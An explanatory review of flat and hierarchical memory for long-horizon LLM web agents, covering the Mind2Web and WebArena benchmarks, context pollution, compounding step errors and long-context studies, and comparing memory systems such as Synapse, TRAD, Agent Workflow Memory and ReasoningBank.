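# Hierarchical and flat memory in long-horizon LLM agents

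## How a web agent works, what it remembers and how it is scored

A large language model (LLM) produces text. To make it carry out tasks, developers run it in a loop. Software gives the model the state of an environment, the model writes an action, and the software executes the action and returns the result. This system is called an agent. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The LLM in an agent is called its backbone model. A web agent is an agent whose environment is a browser.

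Agents can store records of what they have done and search them later. A flat memory keeps all the records in one pool, while a hierarchical memory sorts them into levels, for instance by task, then by stage of the task, then by single action. The arrangement affects which records a search returns, and a step from the wrong website or the wrong point in a task can mislead the agent. Much of the evidence on which arrangement works better comes from web tasks, particularly those in two test sets, Mind2Web and WebArena.

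### One task, step by step

A web agent told to "book a flight to New York" might start on an airline's home page, where it receives a description of the page, called the observation. The observation can be a screenshot, but it is often text, either a simplified copy of the page's HTML or its accessibility tree. According to *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the accessibility tree keeps only the elements that matter for displaying the page and gives each one's role (such as a link), text and properties. It is much shorter than the full HTML.

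Pages are still long. In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) counted 1,135 elements on the average page they collected from real websites. Removing invisible and meaningless ones left about 580. A small language model then ranked these by relevance to the task, and only the top 50, called the candidate elements, were passed to the large model. The correct element was among the 50 in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the test set. In the remaining cases, the large model could not choose the correct element because it was not shown it.

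The model chooses an action from the candidates. *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* (Tan, Gao and Wu, 2026) represents an action as a triple of operation, target and argument. On the airline's page, the operation might be TYPE, the target the field "To Destination Airport or City", and the argument "New York". A click needs no argument. The target is usually an identifier that is valid only on the current page. In WebArena, for example, the model writes "click [1582]" to press a button that the observation lists as "[1582] Add to Cart". On another shop's page, element 1582 may be something else or may not exist, which is a problem when an agent tries to reuse old records.

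The browser executes the action and returns the next page, and the loop repeats as the agent enters the date, clicks the search button, chooses a flight from the list of results and fills in the passenger details. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions from one attempt. The model's context is everything it receives when it chooses an action: the instruction, the current page, earlier steps and anything fetched from memory.

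### Working memory and experience memory

The backbone model does not change while the agent works, so anything it should know about earlier steps has to go back into the context. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, write the choice of action as

a<sub>t</sub> = π(o<sub>t</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>, Q)

where π is the agent's policy, o<sub>t</sub> the current observation, Q the task and m<sub>t</sub> whatever the agent has drawn from memory at step t. Some systems fill m<sub>t</sub> once, at the start of a task; others search again at every step.

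The content of m<sub>t</sub> can come from the task in progress or from earlier tasks. Content from the current task is working memory, and its simplest form is the complete history of the task so far. Halfway through the booking, for example, the agent needs a record that it has already set the destination and that the morning flight was sold out. Content from earlier tasks is experience memory (Hu and colleagues say "experiential"). If the agent booked a flight on a different site last week, the order of steps there may be useful now. The same store can serve both purposes, as it does in Hu and colleagues' formal account.

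Developers can fill an experience memory offline or online. Offline, they process a set of finished recordings before the test begins. Online, the agent works through a stream of tasks, writing memories at the end of each and retrieving them for later ones. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the online set-up. An online memory needs no prepared recordings, but a wrong lesson from an early task stays available for every task after it.

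### Similarity search, flat stores and trees

To find relevant entries, most of these systems use embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between a query q and a stored entry m is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

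Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system computes this score for every entry, keeps the k entries with the highest scores (top-k selection, where k is often a handful) and pastes them into the context. Plain retrieval, also called naive RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), does this with unprocessed past records.

In the flight example, "search for flights to New York" and "pay for the flight to New York" are close in meaning but several pages apart in the task. A cosine score doesn't represent the order of steps unless the stored text mentions it.

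A flat memory, drawn in words, is a list:

- Type the city into the destination field (airline, home page)
- Click "Place Order" (travel agency, checkout)
- Sort the flights by price (travel agency, results page)
- Click "Add to Cart" (shoe shop, product page)

One search runs over all the lines, and any line can come out on top. A hierarchical memory of the same material is a tree:

- Book a flight
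  - *Find flights*: starts when a search form is visible, ends when results are visible
    - Type the city into the destination field
  - *Choose a flight*: starts when results are visible, ends when one flight is selected
    - Sort the flights by price
  - *Pay*: starts when the order summary is visible, ends when a confirmation appears
    - Click "Place Order"
- Buy shoes
  - *Choose a pair*: starts when a product page is visible, ends when the shoes are in the cart
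    - Click "Add to Cart"

The search runs down the tree from task to stage to action. A stage is a part of a task with its own short-term goal, and papers also call it a subgoal or subtask. Some trees give each stage a pre-condition, which describes what must be visible before the stage can begin, and a post-condition, which shows that the stage is finished. For example, when an agent is looking at a list of flights, the page meets the pre-condition of "choose a flight", so the search does not reach "Place Order", which is stored under another stage.

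That protection depends on picking the right branch. If the agent mistakes its stage, the search excludes the useful step along with the useless ones, whereas a search of a flat list could still find it. Trees also take more work to build, because each trajectory has to be cut into stages and described, usually by another call to a language model. Hu and colleagues similarly describe flat stores as simple, easy to extend and good for broad recall, but say that noise and duplicates pile up as they grow. They say layered stores can retrieve with high precision, but that their complexity can itself hurt retrieval.

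However, their survey defines "hierarchical" more narrowly than many papers do. It uses the term only for stores with several linked layers and classifies a tree that forms a single layer as "planar" memory, so a system that its developers call hierarchical may appear there under another heading.

### Context pollution

Context pollution is material in the context that does not fit the current step and makes the model more likely to take a wrong action. Papers use the term for material from two rather different sources.

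In work on web-agent memory, the source is retrieval. Tan and colleagues use the term for retrieved actions that were correct in their original task but are out of sequence on the agent's current page. In their example, the agent is looking for a flight on a TripAdvisor results page, and the best match from a flat search is a click on "Place Order" from an Expedia checkout.

In work on conversation, the source is the model's own earlier output. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, describe a real chat in which a user asked for clustering code using UMAP, a method for mapping complex data into few dimensions, and later asked for t-SNE, a different method, instead. With its first answer still in the context, the model copied a distance setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code and introduced a bug. Without that answer in the context, it wrote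 correct code. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) puts the effect as an inequality that holds on average over instances:

p(correct | U, A) < p(correct | U)

Here U stands for the user's messages and A for the model's own previous replies. Adding A makes a correct answer less likely. (Anthropic's usage is looser, and covers clutter in context windows of all sizes.)

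Deleting the model's replies, the simple remedy suggested by the inequality, severely harms an agent's performance. *Agentic Context Management* includes a test on customer-service tasks with tools, where the results of tool calls exist only in the model's side of the record. With that side deleted, success fell to 0% for every model. Similarly, a web agent that loses the record of its own actions may lose track of which dates it entered two pages ago. It therefore needs to keep a selective record in its working memory.

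### Mind2Web: one recorded path

Mind2Web is a dataset of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. Deng and colleagues hired crowd workers to propose tasks and then demonstrate them in a browser while a tool saved each page and action. At test time, the agent receives a saved page rather than a live site, along with the task and the previous actions, and predicts the next action.

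The test tasks fall into three groups, or splits, according to how far they lie from the 1,009 training tasks:

- Cross-task (252 tasks): new tasks on websites that also occur in training.
- Cross-website (177 tasks): websites that do not occur in training, from familiar domains such as travel or shopping.
- Cross-domain (912 tasks): two whole domains, information and services, that training leaves out.

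The three splits test an experience memory built from the training tasks in different ways. In the cross-task split, the memory may contain another booking on the same airline's site, with the same buttons. In the cross-website split, it can contain only bookings made on other sites, so the order of the steps may carry over but the identifiers do not. Deng and colleagues' models, which had no such memory, scored on average over ten percentage points lower on the other two splits than on cross-task, and about equally on those two. They concluded that the difficulty comes mostly from the variety of site designs, and less from the subject matter.

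Four measures are in use. Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks an acceptable element. *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024) calls the second measure action F1, and Deng and colleagues call it operation F1. It compares the predicted operation and its argument with the recorded ones word by word. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted words that are right, and recall, the share of recorded words that the prediction contains. If the recording has "TYPE New York" and the agent predicts "TYPE New York City", precision is 3/4, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.86. For a click, F1 is the same as accuracy.

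Step success is stricter because it requires both the element and the operation to be right. Task success requires every step of the task to succeed. The step measures are averaged within each task and then across tasks, so a fourteen-step task counts as much as a short one.

Task success on Mind2Web is very low as a result. On the cross-task split, the best of the original models got 52.0% of steps right but completed only 5.2% of tasks. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of steps right would still complete only about 46% of tasks of average length. This is why papers on Mind2Web mostly base their claims on step success rates.

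Mind2Web also gives the agent the correct history at every step. If the agent errs at step two, it still sees the recorded step two when it predicts step three. It therefore never has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes, and it never gets credit for recovering from one. The benchmark can show pollution from bad retrieval, but hardly any from the agent's own past actions.

The best-known flaw is that the scorer accepts only the path the worker recorded. Someone booking a flight can enter either the date or the destination first. But if the worker entered the destination first, an agent that starts with the date fails that step and therefore the whole task. The scorer cannot check whether the agent would have gone on to complete the booking, because the dataset contains only the pages that the worker's own actions produced. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this yields false negatives.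 Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, give the example of a shopper who can filter shoes by size and colour in either order. They added alternatives to the answer key by looking for elements that the recording uses at one step but that are also available at another.

Smaller mismatches also lower the score. Deng and colleagues tried to accept equivalent elements, such as a piece of text inside the right button, but *ScribeAgent* (2024) still reports losing credit for elements that did the same thing but were nested deeper in the page's structure. Its agent also clicked on a text field before typing, as people do, whereas Mind2Web's answer key goes straight to typing. This matters for memory research because a memory built from Mind2Web's training recordings can pick up patterns in those recordings. Some of its gain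 in step success could then come from matching the answer key more closely, without making the agent any better at booking a flight.

### WebArena: the end result

WebArena gives the agent working websites, so it isn't limited to a single path and can scroll, open tabs, go back and try again. Zhou and colleagues built self-hosted copies of an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting platform GitLab and a shop's administration system. They also added a map and reference works such as Wikipedia, and provided scripts that reset everything to the same starting state.

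The benchmark has 812 tasks, and a program scores each by its outcome, regardless of the steps the agent took. If the task is a question, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference by exact match, by required phrases or, where wording varies, by asking a language model whether the two mean the same thing. If the task is to change something, the program checks the site for the change. For example, when the task is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC", the program finds the latest post and verifies that it is in the "nyc" forum and contains the required words. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct response is to report that.

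Element accuracy and step success can't be measured without a reference path, so the main measure is task success. This is closer to what a user wants. The lack of a reference path also means that an agent's mistakes stay in its history and can mislead it later. But a failed task doesn't show whether the memory search, the plan or a single click caused the failure. The scores by website are also coarse. Ye and colleagues count only 48 tasks that span several sites, so one task changes the score for that group by about two percentage points. Five computer science students completed 78% of a sample of the tasks, compared with 14% for the best GPT-4 agent in 2023. Ye and colleagues' agent without memory, which uses the small model GPT-5-mini, now averages 54.8%.

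WebArena has no training recordings like Mind2Web's, so Tan and colleagues start with an empty memory and add to it as the agent succeeds at tasks. Zhou and colleagues wrote the 812 tasks from 241 templates with blanks for names and places, about 3.3 tasks per template. The memory can therefore help, because an agent often meets a task similar to one it has already done. Tasks from the same template can still need different steps. "Fork metaseq" requires copying one code repository, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires finding a set of repositories and copying each one.

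## What a long history does to an agent's success

Agents fail at long tasks more often than at short ones, and there are two common explanations. The first is that the context fills with irrelevant material. By step 30 of a flight booking, an agent that keeps its complete history gives the model 29 earlier pages and actions to read, and few of them matter for the next click. The second is that each additional step is another chance to make a mistake. A designer of agent memory needs to know how much each contributes, because removing old material from the context can prevent any errors it causes but doesn't reduce the number of steps in the booking.

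### The compounding law

Suppose that a task has H steps, that all of them must go right, and that the agent gets each one right with probability r. H is the task's horizon. The chance of getting the first two steps right is r × r, and the chance of getting them all right is

P(success) = r<sup>H</sup>

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to give the horizon at which success falls to a chosen level s:

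H<sub>s</sub> = ln(s) / ln(r)

Some values show how steep the law is:

| Step accuracy r | Success at 10 steps | At 30 steps | At 100 steps | Horizon for 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 4% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. On a benchmark that mostly scores single steps, such as Mind2Web, the same improvement appears as a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

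Sinha and colleagues state that the law assumes constant step accuracy, independent errors, and an agent that never corrects a mistake. Real agents can violate all three assumptions. On WebArena, an agent that opens the wrong page can go back, which raises its success above r<sup>H</sup>. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that in fully predictable test environments, agents that reasoned one step at a time rarely recovered from an early error, while agents that evaluated several steps ahead did so consistently.

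The context matters for the assumption of constant accuracy. If r<sub>t</sub> is the accuracy at step t, the law becomes

P(success) = r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub> × … × r<sub>H</sub>

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 67% of 20-step tasks. If its accuracy falls evenly from 98% to 90% as the history grows, it completes only 29%. The number of steps and the growing history can therefore both contribute to the same failure. An experiment can separate their effects only by changing the context while keeping the number of steps fixed, or by changing the number of steps while keeping the context fixed.

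### Length without distraction

The simplest experiments use single problems, so errors can't compound over many steps. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long input harms performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They used short problems from tests of maths, general knowledge and coding, along with a simple task of summing three out of 50 listed numbers. Between the evidence and the question in each problem, they inserted up to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question exactly.

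Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly when each was lengthened to 30,000 tokens, about as many as in their short form, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

Filler essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They then masked the inserted tokens so that the model could not attend to them, which left only the distance between evidence and question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on the summing task fell from 97% to 47%. Both small open models they tested lost at least 7.9 percentage points on every task. Du and colleagues link the effect to a bias in how training prepares models for different positions in a text.

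The larger commercial models lost much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o dropped seven points on school maths and none on the summing task, and Gemini 2.0 improved by about six points on the maths. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for newer models given a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays before each problem. The accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, and it wrote only about a third as much reasoning as it did without the plays. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 89.6% with or without the plays.

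Length alone can therefore lower step accuracy, though the effect ranges from large to none depending on the model. Du and colleagues also tried having the model copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from the copy in a fresh, short context. On maths problems with about 26,000 inserted tokens, this raised the score of Mistral-7B, the other small model, from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method requires a model that can pick out the right evidence, which was easy here because the evidence was always in one block at the start.

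### Errors that lead to more errors

Part of an agent's history is text the model wrote itself, including any mistakes. Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure the effect of those mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

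All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell, though it would have stayed flat if compounding alone explained the decline. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong.

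Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with fabricated ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The number of turns was fixed, so the comparison isolates the effect of errors in the history. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start because of the history's length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that the model continues the pattern in its context, including the mistakes.

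In models with more than 200 billion parameters, the length effect almost vanished over 100 turns, but self-conditioning remained. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes these models aim for the correct result instead of the most likely continuation. They also point out that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons anew each turn.

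The frequency of self-conditioning is harder to estimate in agents that browse or use tools. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistance), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They warn that judging single steps on such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a useless search because it cannot generate a better next step, rather than because of self-conditioning.

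Huang and colleagues had a language model classify 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 real everyday conversations. It flagged context pollution from earlier replies in 104 replies (14.3%), which came from 59 of the conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 kept the content or style of an earlier answer after the user had asked for something else.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the length of the history caused the errors. For the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, they replaced the model's earlier answers with equally long passages of Wikipedia or unrelated code and generated the reply again. The classifier found no pollution in any of the new replies, which rules out length alone as the source of these particular errors. The lack of pollution is partly true by definition, since code cannot carry over from an answer that has been removed. They also tested only replies that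 the classifier had already flagged, so the result doesn't show how often filler causes errors of its own.

The same study offers some evidence for selection, since replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as or better than keeping the full history. The result may not carry over to tasks like booking a flight, though, because 36.4% of the users' messages needed no history, and the steps of a booking are rarely so independent.

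### Unrelated tasks in a web agent's history

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the web tasks in Mind2Web and WebArena. They took 56 tasks on live websites that a web agent had already completed and split each into two halves, with the second depending on the first. For example, the first half might be to find hotels near an airport and the second to find restaurants "near that airport", so the agent has to recall which airport it was.

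Chung and colleagues inserted records of unrelated tasks between the halves until the history reached a set length of 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. They left out any record that could reasonably be mistaken for the first half. The history contained the inserted records in full, with nothing retrieved from a store as it would be in an experience memory.

Without inserted tasks, GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 44.4% and o4-mini, a reasoning model, had 46.2%. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's rate was 2.7% and o4-mini's was 21.2%. The paper's summary describes a fall from 40–50% to less than 10%, which is true of GPT-4.1 but not of o4-mini.

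The second half of each task required the same work regardless of what came before it, so a longer chain of necessary steps can't explain the drop. The context caused it, but three things about the context changed at once. It was longer, it contained many other goals, and the agent no longer started in the right place. Chung and colleagues set the browser to the last page of the last inserted task to simulate a user who had moved on, so an agent asked about an airport might start on a restaurant site. It then had to work out from the history which site it needed and go back there.

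Many runs failed at this point. Averaged over the different lengths, the agent never returned to the right website in 72% of runs with GPT-4.1, 48% with Claude 3.7, and about 40% with o4-mini and Llama 4. It often carried on with the last inserted task. In one example, it kept looking for restaurants on Yelp when the task was to find a park map for Six Flags in Mexico. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of agent failures, attributes the decline mainly to loops and lost objectives "rather than to outright retrieval failure". This understates the retrieval problem, because for three of the four models, more than half of the failed runs never got back to the right site. Loops were also common, ending 44% of GPT-4.1's runs, but an agent can loop because it has failed to recall what it was doing.

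A condition with equally long neutral text, like Huang and colleagues' filler, would have separated the effect of length from the effect of misleading content. A condition that left the browser on the right site would have shown how much moving it away lowered success. Chung and colleagues did try giving the agent a summary of the relevant history before each action. Three of the four models improved modestly at 150,000 tokens, though in a few cases the agent ignored a correct summary and continued with the wrong task.

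*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested stronger models by enlarging the environment instead of the history. One of its 15 tasks is to collect exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The instruction stays the same, but courses and messages are added until the material the agent would need to read grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 72.0% to 21.3%. However, larger environments also require more work, and most models made more tool calls as the material grew to about 96,000 tokens. The results therefore show that strong agents often fail in large environments, but they do not separate the effect of length from that of extra steps. Opus also had a limit of 200,000 tokens, so at the largest size it lost early material and had to look it up again.

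### The case for step count

Mittal (2026) argues in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The study covers nine models and 10,664 trajectories on four kinds of artificial task. Three give the model a stream of operations: updating account balances, following a variable through reassignments, and editing a short string. Only the fourth requires the agent to gather information by its own actions, as it follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each node to learn where to go next.

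For the three streaming tasks, Mittal compared three ways of presenting the same operations:

- *Natural*: one operation per turn, with the full history in the context.
- *Compressed*: one operation per turn, with only a window of recent history and a carried-over state.
- *Padded*: all operations in a single prompt. Despite the name, this adds no filler.

Mittal measured how the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell as the number of operations grew. Each doubling multiplied the odds by about 0.64 in the natural version, 0.50 in the compressed version and 0.67 in the padded version (log-odds slopes of −0.44, −0.69 and −0.40). An agent that succeeded 90% of the time on two operations would succeed about 61% of the time on 32 operations with the natural slope, and 36% with the compressed slope. The difference between the natural and compressed versions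 was far too large to be chance, while the natural and padded versions did not differ reliably.

Shortening the context made results worse, and Mittal concludes that long contexts are not the problem. But the compressed version tests the effect of truncation. It keeps recent turns whether or not they are relevant, so the model loses information it needs unless the carried-over state is complete and correct. Mittal's own explanation is that the model loses the earlier reasoning it was building on.

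Sinha and colleagues made a similar cut and got the opposite result. Accuracy on their adding task improved when they kept only the most recent turns, and smaller windows worked better. In that task, the model needs only the latest total from its history, so the cut removes old errors and nothing useful. Whether cutting history helps evidently depends on what is removed.

Agents can repeat finished work when they lose too much of their history. *T1* (2026), on training agents to use a computer's command line, describes a run in which 98.3% of attempts to summarise the full history failed because of a configuration error. The agents continued with only a short fragment of their history, repeated work they had finished, and took 30 turns on average instead of 22. Agents can also repeat themselves when they keep the full history. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon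 Tasks* (2026), 42.6% of one agent's tool calls on a research benchmark were repeats. A trained context manager that kept a record of requirements, leads and failed searches reduced this repetition.

Mittal's comparison also lacks the condition that would settle the question, in which irrelevant text is added but the number of operations stays the same. In the natural and padded versions, each new operation adds text, so steps and length grow together. The similar slopes of these two versions suggest that spreading a task over many turns isn't what makes it fail, but they don't show that length is harmless.

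Mittal also found that accuracy on single steps fell from 0.58 in the first third of long trajectories to 0.44 in the last third, which fits poorly with a constant step accuracy. The cause could be growing or polluted context, or an early error that makes every later result wrong, such as a mistake in the third operation that leaves every balance from then on off by ten.

On the chain task, Mittal did not vary the context at all. Its results do allow a check of the compounding law, because doubling the number of steps should square the success rate (r<sup>16</sup> is r<sup>8</sup> × r<sup>8</sup>). The last column gives that square:

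| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Law's value for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% | 0% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
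| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rates of the three models that still did well at eight steps then fell abruptly, and much further than the law predicts. Across all four kinds of task, the law's geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, so the law describes much of the data fairly well, but not these abrupt falls. Qwen2.5-7B improved between four and sixteen steps. Every measured rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 trials for each. With so few trials, a measured rate of 13% is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 4% and 38%.

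The paper's text puts eight of the nine models at or near the ceiling at two steps, but its table shows seven. A more serious problem is that Mittal projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step tasks from an average step accuracy of 0.61. By the compounding law, success should be about 2% at eight steps (0.61<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.02) and practically zero at a hundred. A 42% success rate at eight steps would need a step accuracy of about 0.90, and 24% at a hundred steps would need 0.986. Averaging separate curves for weak and strong models could produce a similarly slow decline, but the paper describes applying the law to a single average accuracy. The projections for WebArena and other benchmarks use the same calculation, so they are not usable.

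The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Small or older models lose accuracy quickly on chains of dependent operations, and crude truncation makes this worse. Mittal acknowledges that the tasks are synthetic and that testing nine models cannot show that all others follow the same curve.

### How far current agents get

Sixteen steps is short by current standards. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that its agents averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench (software repair) and 33 on TerminalBench (command-line work), with some runs reaching 200. If agents could not recover from any error, they would need to get 99.65% of steps right to complete half of all 200-step tasks.

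Long runs can also be productive. On the hard web tasks in *Odysseys* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5% with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with 200. Wrong clicks often played little part in the remaining failures. In one, the agent spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for a birthday weekend in New York and filtering baseball games, then ran out of steps before writing the trip plan it was asked for. It had gathered plenty of information but lost track of what the information was for. A record of the goal and the remaining stages might address this problem.

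METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. Its time horizon is the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR updated its measurements in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

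Hours of human work do not convert directly into steps, and the risk of failure does not compound over hours the way the compounding law says it does over steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. If every extra minute of work added the same risk of failure, difficulty would have risen steadily across that range.

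## Flat memories of past runs, their gains and their wrong retrievals

Small improvements in step accuracy add up over a long task, and one way to achieve them is to show the agent how earlier tasks went. Four memory systems that do this for web agents appeared between 2023 and 2025: Synapse, TRAD, Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) and ReasoningBank. AWM keeps a separate pool of entries for each website, while the others each keep a single pool. The systems differ mainly in what an entry contains, which can be a whole trajectory, a single step, a routine or a short lesson. The original tests of Synapse, TRAD and AWM used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so those scores are outdated, but researchers still use Synapse and AWM as baselines for newer systems.

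### What goes into the memory and what comes out

*Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stores whole successful trajectories. For each Mind2Web training task, it embeds the website's name, its domain and the task description, and stores the recorded trajectory under that embedding. When a new task arrives, Synapse embeds the same three items, finds the stored tasks with the closest embeddings and puts their trajectories into the context as examples. An agent booking a flight to New York might see three complete bookings from other travel sites, from the home page to the payment, even when it only needs to pick a date.

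Whole trajectories are long, so to fit them in the prompt, Zheng and colleagues showed the model only the top five elements of the current page and the top three of earlier pages, whereas the original Mind2Web agent used 50. The correct element was among the top five in only 53% of cases, down from 86%, but step success still rose.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *TRAD*, objected that most steps in a retrieved trajectory have little to do with the agent's next action. TRAD therefore searches for single steps, and it does so by comparing thoughts. A thought is a short statement of the current situation and what to do about it. People write thoughts for a small set of recorded steps, and a language model that can see the correct actions writes them for the rest. At test time, TRAD works as follows:

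1. The agent looks at the current page, with some retrieved examples to help it, and writes a thought.
2. The system compares this thought with all the stored thoughts by cosine similarity and takes the best matches, each from a different trajectory.
3. It adds neighbouring steps from the same trajectories and labels each with its position relative to the match.
4. It adds recent steps from the current task, so that the agent's own situation has the same form as the examples.
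5. The model chooses an action.

In tests that added steps on only one side of the match, adding two steps after it worked best. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the thought already covers what has happened so far, so examples of what comes next are more useful.

AWM stores routines, which *Agent Workflow Memory* calls workflows. A language model reads finished runs and writes out the parts that are likely to recur, with placeholders instead of specific values. For example, it might extract a routine for finding a product on Amazon from a run in which the agent bought cat food there, replacing "cat food" with "{product-name}". Each step describes the page, gives the reason for the action and then gives the action.

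If recordings are available, AWM extracts all its routines before the test. Otherwise it learns online. The agent attempts a task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, and only attempts judged successful produce new routines. Later routines can build on earlier ones. On WebArena's map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name and then used those steps in a routine for getting a place's zip code. The agent receives every routine for the website it is on, without a similarity search. AWM's memory is therefore flat only within a site, and an agent on a shoe shop's site doesn't receive an airline's checkout routine.

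*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps even less of the original run. A language model judges each finished attempt and then extracts several lessons from it, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a short text. The lessons are strategies from successful attempts and warnings from failed ones. For a new task, an embedding search finds the most similar past experiences, and their lessons go into the agent's standing instructions. In one example, the lessons on finding information about a particular user began with advice to look for navigation links. As the agent completed more tasks, the advice grew to include checking identifiers and using the site's search filters.

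### How much the memories helped

Synapse raised GPT-3.5's average step success rate over the three Mind2Web splits from 17.4% to 27.1%, a relative gain of 56%. Most of the gain came from shorter pages and a fixed set of example trajectories rather than from memory. When Zheng and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time, these two brought the average to 26.0%. Choosing the examples by similarity then added 1.4 percentage points on the cross-task split, 1.5 on cross-website and 0.2 on cross-domain. The retrieved examples were also least similar to the test tasks on the cross-domain split, where the memory contained nothing from the right domain. In a rerun of Synapse for the TRAD experiments, retrieval had an even smaller effect, raising the overall share of correct steps from 26.4% to 26.6%.

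TRAD reached 28.0% with the same model. Zhou and colleagues found almost no advantage over Synapse on the cross-task split (30.8% against 30.6%) and the largest advantage on the cross-domain split (28.0% against 25.9%). Without the neighbouring steps, TRAD's overall score fell to 24.5%, lower than Synapse's, so a matching step is a poor example when the agent can't see what came next. On an insurance company's websites, TRAD completed 92.5% of office tasks, compared with 65.0% for an agent given randomly chosen example steps.

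AWM's largest gain was on WebArena with GPT-4, where it completed 35.5% of tasks. The best earlier agent without site-specific human help, built on the BrowserGym framework, completed 23.5%, or 15.0% when it saw only the accessibility tree, as AWM did. Because many WebArena tasks share a template, *Agent Workflow Memory* also reports a test with only one task per template, where AWM still led by 33.2% to 20.5%.

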